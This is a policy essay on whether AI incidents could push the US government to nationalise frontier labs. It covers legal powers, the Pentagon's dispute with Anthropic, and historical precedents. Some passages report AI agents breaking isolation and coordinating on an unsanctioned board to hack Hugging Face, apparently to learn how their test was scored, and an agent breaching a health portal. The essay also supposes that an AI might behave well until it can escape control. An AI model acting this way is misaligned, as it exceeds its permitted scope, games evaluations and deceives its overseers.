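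Since the definition includes a change of policy, it is trivially true that warning shots change policy. What people disagree about is whether the change would be a takeover or something milder. The argument for a takeover has five premises:

1. A serious incident happens while people can still bring AI under control.
2. People notice the incident and blame AI for it.
3. Officials conclude that private control of the labs is at fault.
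4. They choose a takeover over regulation, lawsuits or a pause.
5. They act soon enough, and competently enough, to reduce the danger.

A takeover could happen without the last premise, but it wouldn't do much good. If each premise has a 70% chance of holding once the ones before it hold, all five hold only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). But there can be many incidents. If each had a 10% chance of leading to a takeover, independently of the others, ten incidents would give a 65% chance of at least one takeover (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice they wouldn't be independent, because people might get used to AI incidents or become angrier with each one.

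### Forecasts of a government project

The best-known version of the argument is the forecast that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compares AI to Covid. In early March 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to treat AI the same way, doing little for years and then a great deal at once, after some frightening demonstrations and a growing consensus among scientists and officials. Two and a half years later, his forecast has fared unevenly:

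| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shocking jumps in ability around 2025 and 2026 | Happened; Anthropic judged Mythos too good at hacking for general release |
| A terrifying demonstration, perhaps AI hacking critical systems by itself | Partly happened; agents broke into outside companies and government sites, with limited damage |
| A sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027 | Mixed; some members of Congress are alarmed, while the president has praised the labs' self-policing |
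| Labs merge more or less "voluntarily", and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, between late 2026 and 2028 | Not begun |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | Not begun |

The technical half of the forecast has held up much better than the political half, but it is too early to call the political half wrong because his dates for the project run to 2028. His main precedent also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb began only in December 1941.

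Aschenbrenner expected the project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. He didn't think it had to be a literal nationalisation. If officials made the main decisions, though, it would still be nationalisation as defined here, even with private shareholders.

Some calls for such a project have come without an accident. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that a congressional advisory body, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The paper itself is concerned with espionage, and says China has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs. Aschenbrenner also thought the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs was a fairly likely trigger. Such a discovery would make a more direct case for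 government control than a malfunction would, because intelligence agencies can offer protection that a company can't buy.

Members of Congress have also proposed preparing for a takeover. The phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which the Cairo Review found in Senator Blackburn's draft, had already appeared in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. It would create a Department of Energy testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and a company that refused, or released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

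Under the clause on nationalisation, the programme would give Congress options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work on broad goals for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that get round human control. The clause wouldn't give anybody the power to carry out the options.

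The bill also treats incidents separately from nationalisation. It defines a loss-of-control scenario to include any system that breaks its operators' rules or exceeds their intended scope, so several events of 2026 would easily qualify. Such incidents would become data for the programme, but the work on nationalisation depends on a forecast that superintelligence is coming, so an accident would matter to that work mainly as evidence of how close superintelligence is.

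The Cairo Review lists four triggers that could push Washington towards much deeper control:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its developer admits that general release is unsafe.
- Regulators learn too late about a major training run, a jump in capability or a release, or can't evaluate it independently.
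- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models, and the state demands assured access and the right to override the company.
- China makes a breakthrough, a large loophole opens in the control of offshore compute, or a rival state combines frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American advantage.

Military dependence can build up one contract at a time, without any shock. The triggers would also lead first to operational integration, the stage before outright seizure. Anyone waiting for one dramatic incident could therefore miss the more likely, gradual route to nationalisation.

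### Whether people notice an incident and blame AI

The events of 2026 support the premise that incidents will happen while people can still respond, but they are weaker evidence about more capable systems. An AI that could escape human control, and wanted to, would have a reason to behave well until it was ready, so clumsy failures might become rarer as the danger grows.

The clearest incident came in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.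 The attack could not be blamed on a foreign government or criminal gang.

Other incidents became public much more slowly. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned of the breach in August, told the Australian government only on 10 September through a public mailbox, and left it off a list of incidents published days later. Australia's prime minister eventually made it public.

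People will probably blame AI once they know the facts, but whether they learn them in time depends heavily on the labs. A company that fears nationalisation has one more reason to keep quiet. Outside researchers with enough access can find some of what a company misses or hides, as Transluce did.

### Whether officials blame private control

People could interpret the same break-in as one company's mistake, as the result of a race that pushes every company to hurry, or as proof that no private firm should be building such systems. Only the last interpretation leads naturally to nationalisation. If racing is to blame, a binding limit on how fast all labs develop AI would also address the cause.

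Some evidence suggests that racing contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. Görgen, citing the *New York Times*, writes that OpenAI employees had warned management months earlier that nobody was monitoring new models adequately during tests. Managers told them that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. This is what one would expect from a coordination problem, but a badly run company without rivals might also have ignored the warning.

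Officials nevertheless treated the incident mostly as a failure of one company's controls. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, 2026). A legal advocacy group had already sued the company under the state's anti-hacking law. Both plaintiffs assume that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by taking more care. A court that agreed could order damages or better safeguards but would have little reason to question private ownership.

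Commentators have been more willing than officials to blame private control. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs, but officials with the power to act on that view haven't adopted it.

### Why the response has been milder

Mythos was a warning shot in which a capability, rather than an accident, caused the alarm. It changed federal policy, but only a little. In late May the administration pulled back an executive order on frontier models, then in June issued a slightly modified version, which included a voluntary scheme for showing officials unreleased models. The Cairo Review calls the result "state access without formal state control".

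A takeover at that point would have gained the government little of what it wanted from Mythos. Anthropic had voluntarily restricted the model and offered to help officials defend against it, and the National Security Agency was reportedly already using it. If the company had refused to share the model, or released it widely despite officials' objections, the case for stronger action would have been much better. The restriction on Fable 5 and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show that officials will pressure a lab when they disagree with it.

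The Hugging Face break-in also drew a mild response at first. A group of House Democrats demanded explanations from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). Their party didn't control the House, so they couldn't schedule hearings themselves.

The main federal response to the summer's incidents was the White House accord of 29 September, in which AI developers promised internal controls and outside audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes this as continued self-regulation. The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump saw "tremendous self-policing", called the accord "morally binding"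 and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audit reports. In June the administration had asked to see models itself, but this time it left the checking to auditors hired by the companies.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by national intelligence director Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office among the other members. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Clayton's appointment fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that the national security state would get involved. But Trump tasked the group with keeping America in the lead and protecting Americans'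 interests, and said nothing about taking control of a lab.

An alarming event can also lead a government to speed up technological development. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States spent heavily on science and founded NASA. Officials who see an AI incident mainly as a sign of how powerful the technology has become might help the labs build faster. Trump seemed to lean towards this view at the signing of the accord, where he repeatedly praised the executives for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth".

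A takeover was unattractive in 2026 because the known damage was limited, the companies were cooperating at least formally, and data-centre investment was lifting both the economy and the stock market. The government had also barely tried its milder options. It had not fined a lab under a binding federal safety rule or required a federal licence for a training run. It would be odd for an administration to go straight to the most expensive option before trying these.

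More broadly, a technology's importance to national security is probably not enough to make governments take it over. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* points out that every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private companies developed it and mostly still supply it. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing. The state is a customer for these technologies, often not the largest, because large-scale nationalisation is costly and usually unnecessary.

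Aschenbrenner compares AI with nuclear weapons, for which private firms make components but may never possess a completed bomb. Whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or electricity depends on what a single model can do. Electricity from one supplier is much like electricity from another, and no power company can threaten the state with it. If one lab had a system that could disable an army's computers, it would look much riskier for the state to remain a customer. Mythos made AI somewhat more like nuclear weapons, but officials still responded as customers and occasional inspectors.

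### Two crises that did end in a takeover

The US government took over the railways during the First World War. When the country entered the war in April 1917, almost 700 railway companies promised to run their lines as one system under a voluntary board. By winter, loaded freight cars had jammed the yards and ports of the east coast. The companies still had their own revenues to protect, and the law restricted them from pooling traffic and earnings. President Wilson took control on 28 December, using a power Congress had given the president in 1916 to seize transport systems in wartime. Congress later guaranteed the owners roughly their average earnings from the three years before the takeover, and the railways returned to private management in March 1920.

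The 1917 railway takeover is probably the closest American precedent for nationalising the AI labs to solve a coordination problem. The railways tried a voluntary pact, but competition and legal limits weakened it, and officials decided that one manager would do better. The labs now also have a voluntary pact and face an antitrust suit over an alleged slowdown. But in 1917 the country was at war, blocked rail yards made the failure visible, and a law allowing the takeover was already in place. The state also knew it wanted the railways to move more goods. With AI, officials would first have to decide whether they were taking over the labs to slow development or speed it up.

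Airport security changed hands even more quickly. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines were responsible for screening passengers and hired contractors to do it. Government auditors had complained for years about the screeners' low pay and high turnover. On 19 November, ten weeks after the attacks, President Bush signed a law that made screening a federal job. A year later, federal employees had taken over at almost all commercial airports.

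Blaming private airport screeners for the September 11 attacks was only partly fair, because federal rules at the time allowed passengers to carry small knives. But thousands of deaths made a strong response certain, and the poorly paid contractors were easy to blame and had few defenders. After an AI warning shot, officials may likewise blame private control even where the facts are mixed.

Congress took over only the screening, however. The airlines stayed private and received billions of dollars in federal aid. In the AI equivalent, government employees would test each model before release, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their owners and went on competing. A deadly AI incident might well produce a law like this within months. It would be a large change, but it would leave the race to train models mostly as it was.

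Other federal takeovers have followed financial failure. The government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 because they were close to collapse, and it acquired most of General Motors through the company's bankruptcy in 2009. Owners who are about to lose everything have little power to resist, and the price is low. Schneier and Sanders propose nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic in the same situation. According to InternetUA's summary, they think the companies could fail financially because models cost huge sums to train and can be out of date in months, while Chinese developers give away models that are only slightly behind.

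A market crash might therefore be a better opportunity for nationalisation than a safety incident. A crash didn't look imminent in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion. But a serious safety incident could also cause a financial crisis at a lab, if lawsuits and lost customers left it unable to pay for its compute.

### The labs' warnings and public opinion

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames the labs for the calls for public ownership. Ma reports that Sacks faulted AI executives for dwelling on enormous risks without explaining the benefits. He thought Altman and Amodei had begun to walk back their predictions of mass job losses, "but the damage to public trust is done". Sacks opposes nationalisation and warned that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress.

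The Cairo Review extends the charge from jobs to security, arguing that the more lab leaders describe AI as close to a weapon, the stronger the case they make for state authority over it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the nuclear comparison for a similar reason, saying that he recommends his chips to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody".

Sacks is right that such warnings make a takeover easier to defend. Aschenbrenner's case rests on treating AI as a weapon, and Ackerman argues similarly. But the warnings can't account for all of the public's distrust. People would still hear about agents breaking into health systems if executives stopped talking about danger, and most people don't take the labs at their word. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed. Only 9% thought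 these were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

The survey also shows how much government involvement people would accept:

| Proposal or view | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Independent review of the most powerful systems before release | 89% |
| Federal power to block a release that poses a risk | 81% |
| AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, proposed by "a Senator" | 69% |
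| The same transfer, proposed by Bernie Sanders | 64% |
| Government has the final say in safety disputes | 49% |

Verasight gave the two versions of the stock question to random halves of the sample, so naming Sanders probably lowered support by a few points. Almost two-thirds support is still remarkable for a plan this close to nationalisation. But the question allowed only degrees of support or opposition, so some people with no opinion may have chosen support. On safety disputes, where people could say they weren't sure, 35% did, and 15% wanted the companies to decide. The stock question is also about who owns the shares, and someone who wants a dividend from OpenAI may not want officials to run it.

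*Popularist Public Ownership* (People's Policy Project, 2026) reports a September poll of Democratic voters that comes closer to asking about nationalisation. Far more respondents supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. This is weak evidence about the country as a whole, because the group favours public ownership and surveyed only one party's voters.

Other polls found that the public wants more control over AI but doesn't have much faith in those who would exercise it. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that by October 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage it.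 Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* found that 52% of voters considered big technology companies the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% chose big government. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%.

Public opinion therefore doesn't look like the main obstacle to a takeover. A president who nationalised a lab after a deadly incident could probably find majority support, at least for a while. But people prefer outside review and the power to block releases, which would be cheaper and quicker to introduce. A politician who only needed to satisfy voters could adopt those measures without nationalising the lab.

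### Acting in time

A takeover would have to happen fast to help. Wilson seized the railways nearly nine months after the US entered the First World War, once a voluntary scheme had failed. Federal airport screening was not fully operating until more than a year after the September 11 attacks. In Gan's model of the AI race, the period from automated machine-learning engineering to superhuman science lasts less than 15 months with five racing labs. If a warning shot came at the start of that period and officials moved as quickly as they did after September 11, the new project would be fully operating less than a month before the period ended.

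Haste also makes mistakes more likely. According to the Cairo Review, the main American risk is that the government leaves the labs alone until a crisis forces it to intervene in a rush, on improvised legal grounds. Airport screening also gives reason to doubt the government's competence after a takeover. In 2015, 14 years after the federal government took over screening to keep banned items off planes, undercover federal testers got such items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

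Aschenbrenner shared much of this pessimism. He expected the government to act late and clumsily and wasn't confident that its project would handle the danger well, though he thought start-ups would do worse. He therefore wanted officials to begin a couple of years before the critical period, so that they had time to secure the labs, brief key people and get a merged organisation working. A government persuaded only by a disaster would lose those years. The planning clause in S. 2938 could save some of that time if officials used it to settle in advance who would run a national project, under what law and for what purpose.

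## What the US government could compel, and what it would get

A takeover would succeed only if the government had the legal power to carry it out and the lab stayed at the frontier afterwards, and neither is certain. Under current law, the government can put heavy pressure on a lab as a customer but has little power to become its owner. If the lab's best people left after a takeover, it might not be worth owning.

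### What the Defense Production Act allows

American officials often turn to the Defense Production Act when a company is reluctant to cooperate. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the law's three working parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III authorises loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and some smaller powers.

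"National defence" now has a broad meaning. In October 2026 the administration put $42 million of the Act's money towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). A president who can classify a pipeline as a defence need could easily classify a frontier model as one too.

Only Title I could force a lab to do much. How far it reaches depends on what the government demands, as Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. President Biden's use of the Act to collect safety-test results makes it harder for a lab to claim that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, he wrote for the legal site Lawfare, but that doesn't make every demand lawful. Different demands would probably fare something like this:

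| Demand | Fit with Title I |
|---|---|
| Serve the government before other customers | Good; this is the Act's ordinary use |
| Supply an existing model without the lab's limits on use | Disputed; the product is the same but the terms are new |
| Retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain tasks | Poor; the lab doesn't sell such a product |
| Hand over shares or seats on the board | None; Title I deals with contracts and supplies, not ownership |

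The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders would help a lab resist, though the department could rewrite them. A supplier may turn down an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. It can often also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use, which might cover a model that a lab keeps in-house.

Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The law firm Jones Walker describes this power as largely untested since the Korean War. A president might try to use it to assign data-centre capacity to one project, which would come close to taking a company's compute without taking the company itself. But the president can control how a material reaches the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without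 seriously disrupting normal supply.

The Act expires unless Congress renews it. Most of its powers were due to end on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), written for a stopgap funding bill, moved the date to 11 December. The stopgap became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Another lapse is quite possible, since one occurred as recently as October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

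A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but limit Title I's priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. Presidents declare national emergencies fairly freely, so the new condition might not restrain a president for long.

The Act's provision on voluntary agreements between companies may be more useful for the coordination problem than anything in Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists it among the sections that never expire. Firms that act under an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The president must first find a possible threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do. During the Covid pandemic, federal emergency managers used this power to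 let medical suppliers plan together. A pact among labs to slow training might qualify, but nobody has tried it, and it would bind only the labs that signed.

### Seizing a company without Congress

The original Act of 1950 gave the president the power to requisition property. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes, and nothing in the present Act replaces it.

A president might still try to seize a lab without a statute that allowed it. Harry Truman did this with steel mills in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's mills, relying on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power had to come from Congress or the Constitution,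 and he found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes.

Courts now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress:

- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the answer may depend on events.
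- If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb".

A president who seized a lab without a new statute couldn't count on the first category. Congress once included a requisition power in the Act and later dropped it, which a court might read as a refusal to grant that power. Government lawyers would reply that Congress has never ruled out seizing an AI lab and that the danger is new.

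They might also cite an old conscription law that is still in force. It lets the president order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. No court has decided whether a general-purpose AI model would count as such a good. In 1952 the government admitted that it hadn't met the conditions of the seizure laws then available.

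Even an unlawful seizure could achieve a lot before a court stopped it. Truman's government held the steel mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled, and then gave them back. Officials who held a lab for 55 days could copy its weights, and they would keep what they had learned even if a court ordered them to return the weights.

### Compensation, and what only Congress could do

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally market value, for private property it takes for public use. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described Anthropic as a $380 billion company in February, and by autumn the company was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion. At that valuation, and with OpenAI at its March valuation of $852 billion, buying both would cost nearly $3 trillion, or roughly two-fifths of annual federal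 spending.

Officials couldn't frighten investors and then pay the lower price. In a 1961 case about land in Virginia, the Supreme Court said that compensation must ignore any fall in value caused by the planned taking. The government might also have to pay for copying a lab's weights, even if the lab kept the originals, because the Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property.

A president can't spend trillions without an appropriation from Congress. A lasting takeover would probably also need a statute for other purposes, such as merging rival companies against their owners' wishes or forbidding everyone else to train frontier models. Congress went about that far with nuclear energy in 1946, when it put fissile material under government ownership.

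Congress can also pass the law before the crisis. In July 2008 it gave a regulator the power to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the regulator used that power in September. Nothing comparable exists for AI labs. The planning clause on nationalisation in the bill S. 2938 would only call for options.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government nearly tested its powers in early 2026. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into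 its AI contracts.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Officials warned that if it refused, they might label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to get the software anyway, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The Center for American Progress complained that these threats contradicted each other, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. But a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and a customer has most reason to worry about reliability when it depends on the product.

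Anthropic refused on 26 February. By the next day, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act and turned to the supply-chain label and a government-wide ban. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The Pentagon had based the label on two laws, and the courts have so far split on them. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the other, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the department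 considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the panel's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

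The Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's limits but ended up with an order to stop using it. It could do without Claude partly because it had other suppliers. By February all of Anthropic's main competitors had supplied their technology to a new military network, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Still, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos in June.

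If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, officials will have strong leverage over any lab that depends on government work, because they will be able to exclude it from that work. But the courts still haven't decided whether the government can force a lab to supply a model on the government's terms.

### The restriction on Fable 5

In June the government controlled the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 without owning any part of the company. Anthropic had already judged the model ready for the public when officials restricted it, according to The Cairo Review. The government gave no evidence or details of the reported way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and didn't justify a broad restriction.

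The legal basis was unclear, because officials had acted much like the licensing body that the president's executive order had just rejected. But Anthropic had practical reasons to comply with a weak legal claim. Labs need the government's help with chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets. A cloud company that shares the government's concerns, as Amazon apparently did over Fable 5, can also stop serving a model without the lab's agreement. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers could become regulators of a sort, and a government that can persuade two or three of them hardly needs to own a lab to block a release.

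Under this kind of control, customers who fear that Washington may suddenly cut off an American model have more reason to choose an open one, quite possibly from China. Such control also works much better for stopping a release than for getting a better model built. To stay at the frontier, a government needs the lab's staff to keep inventing, and they can do that badly without breaking any law.

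### How coercion could leave a lab behind

Hallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blog post written after the Pentagon dispute, follows this problem to its end. Hallard spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab. The scenario is a thought experiment with invented events, and it assumes that the government wins every legal fight:

1. The government uses contract priority to get an existing Claude model on its own terms. Within three months the model is no longer at the frontier.
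2. It demands the newest model and gets it without the disputed contract terms. But the model itself refuses some military and surveillance tasks, because Anthropic trained it to.
3. The government demands a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic says no such product exists, loses in court and has to make one.
4. Staff stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. The new version takes twice as long as usual.
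5. Three or four key people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers. Managers have to reorganise their teams, which slows unrelated work.
6. Investors begin to worry about political interference. The lab has promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of compute and now struggles to raise the money.
7. The government guarantees those debts in return for board seats, reporting duties and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff.
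8. Employees' shares lose value, so people who came for the money leave too. Customers drift away, and the lab loses the data and revenue it needs for the next model.

At the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind the frontier.

The argument rests on Hallard's claim that there is no recipe for a frontier model. A steel mill can keep making the same steel under new managers, but a lab has to keep discovering methods, and much of what its researchers know about doing that isn't written down. Hallard points out that Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars and still hadn't returned to the top group. Many leading researchers are already rich, so they can afford to quit on principle. Because labs use their own models to write code, a lab that falls slightly behind also has worse tools for catching up.

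Even a modest slowdown could matter. Hallard put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab normally releases a major model every four months and coercion doubles that time. After two releases, the lab would be eight months behind schedule, more than the whole lead.

The events of 2026 fit parts of this scenario badly. Anthropic fought the government in public for most of the year, and investors didn't abandon it. Its valuation was on course to grow more than fivefold between February and the autumn. The company also produced Mythos and Fable 5 in the months after the ultimatum. This is only a partial test, because the government punished Anthropic for refusing but never forced it to retrain a model, and employees may even have been proud of the refusal. Still, it suggests that investors can tolerate a lot of political risk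 while the models keep improving, so the financial part of the scenario looks weaker than the part about staff.

Each step also depends on the ones before it, and a government could stop at any of them. If officials only wanted priority access, they might get it and leave the lab largely intact.

### States that kept their scientists

Governments have sometimes run frontier research for years. During the Second World War the Manhattan Project gathered many of the best physicists in America and Britain, and most of them stayed until the bomb was finished. They had volunteered, and many feared that Germany would build one first. The army planned to put the scientists at Los Alamos in uniform, but several leading physicists objected, and the staff remained civilians employed by the University of California. The end of the war removed their shared purpose, and the director, Robert Oppenheimer,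 and many senior colleagues left within months.

The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and Title I of the Defense Production Act exempts employment contracts from its priority power. The Soviet Union kept its nuclear scientists through privilege and fear. Pyotr Kapitsa fell out with Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief in charge of the project, and lost his institute. Most of the others stayed, and the country tested a bomb in 1949. But Soviet scientists couldn't move to a rival employer or leave the country, so their case is a poor guide to what an American government could do.

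Los Alamos is a better guide, but it was a new laboratory, so the government didn't have to take over a company or persuade its staff to accept a new owner they might dislike. Whether AI researchers would stay probably depends on why the government took over. Some of the lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* might welcome a national project that promised to go slower. A project that began by removing a model's refusals would lose those same people. If Hallard is right that alignment researchers would leave first, the lab's safety expertise would decline faster than its pace of development.

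### Taking every lab at once

In Hallard's scenario, only one of several labs is coerced, so unhappy staff can move to another. A government could prevent this by taking over all the frontier labs at once. Researchers who wanted to work on the most capable American models would then have to work for the state, and investors and customers would have no independent American rival to switch to.

This is a good reply to part of the argument. It deals with poaching, the easiest way for a lab to lose people. It also means that a slow national project would still be the most advanced in the country, and could fall behind only labs abroad or developers working with open models.

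But researchers could still retire, found companies in other fields, or stay and do the minimum. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where an American takeover law would have little power over the staff. Many researchers in the United States are there on visas, and Hallard notes that the government could use those visas as leverage. That might drive them away, since people on temporary visas are often the best placed to work elsewhere. Requiring everyone on the project to have a security clearance would exclude many foreign researchers even if they wanted to stay.

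Pay would be another problem. Most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, a tiny fraction of what top AI researchers earn. The government could avoid this cap by hiring through a contractor, as it did at Los Alamos, but it would still struggle to replace shares that might double in a year.

All these difficulties may shrink as labs automate their research. Hallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated work. The second would be much easier to control, because a government knows how to replace executives. Officials could therefore wait until staff had less power to resist. But waiting conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to begin a couple of years before the critical period, when a project would need the staff most. A government that waited for an easy takeover might get control only after the labs had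 made their most dangerous decisions.

### Would state control stifle innovation?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thinks a takeover would fail even if the staff stayed. He argues that nobody knows in advance which technical ideas will work, but competing firms try many of them and the failures drop out. In his view, a government that owned the labs would have to choose which ideas and companies to support, and would tend to protect the choices it had already made. Companies would then put their effort into pleasing officials.

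Thierer cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, who chaired it in the late 1970s, decided that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that it had to be abolished. More recently, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer prefers broad taxes or general rules to any public ownership, including small equity stakes.

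The U.S. Steel case is good evidence that officials will use a stake for political ends. The airline case is less relevant because the airlines were private. The board did harm by keeping out new competitors and fixing prices, which a government can do without owning anything. State ownership doesn't always stop innovation. France nationalised the carmaker Renault in 1945, and Renault's small 4CV became the first French car to sell more than a million, though the company still had to compete with Citroën and Peugeot. The Pentagon also paid for the network that grew into the internet, although private firms built most of what people now use it for.

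So the main danger to innovation seems to come from ending competition more than from public ownership. That complicates the case for nationalisation as a solution to the coordination problem. If the state owned several labs and let them compete, it would keep much of the experimentation that Thierer values, but also much of the race. Merging them would stop the domestic race but leave one organisation to choose which ideas to try.

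Slower innovation is a serious drawback for someone who wants a takeover in order to beat China, but part of the goal for someone who wants AI to develop more slowly. Safety research also advances by trying many ideas, so even a merged project that slowed its capability work would need several independent safety teams with enough freedom to prove one another wrong.

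## What pooling compute and security would gain

The case for a merged project doesn't rest only on ending the race at home. Supporters also expect practical gains from putting the labs' chips, staff and secrets under one management:

- The labs would stop training several similar models side by side.
- One developer with all the chips could get further ahead of foreign rivals.
- It could spend spare compute on safety research without falling behind.
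- Inspectors would have fewer sites to watch.
- The state could guard the model weights as it guards military secrets.
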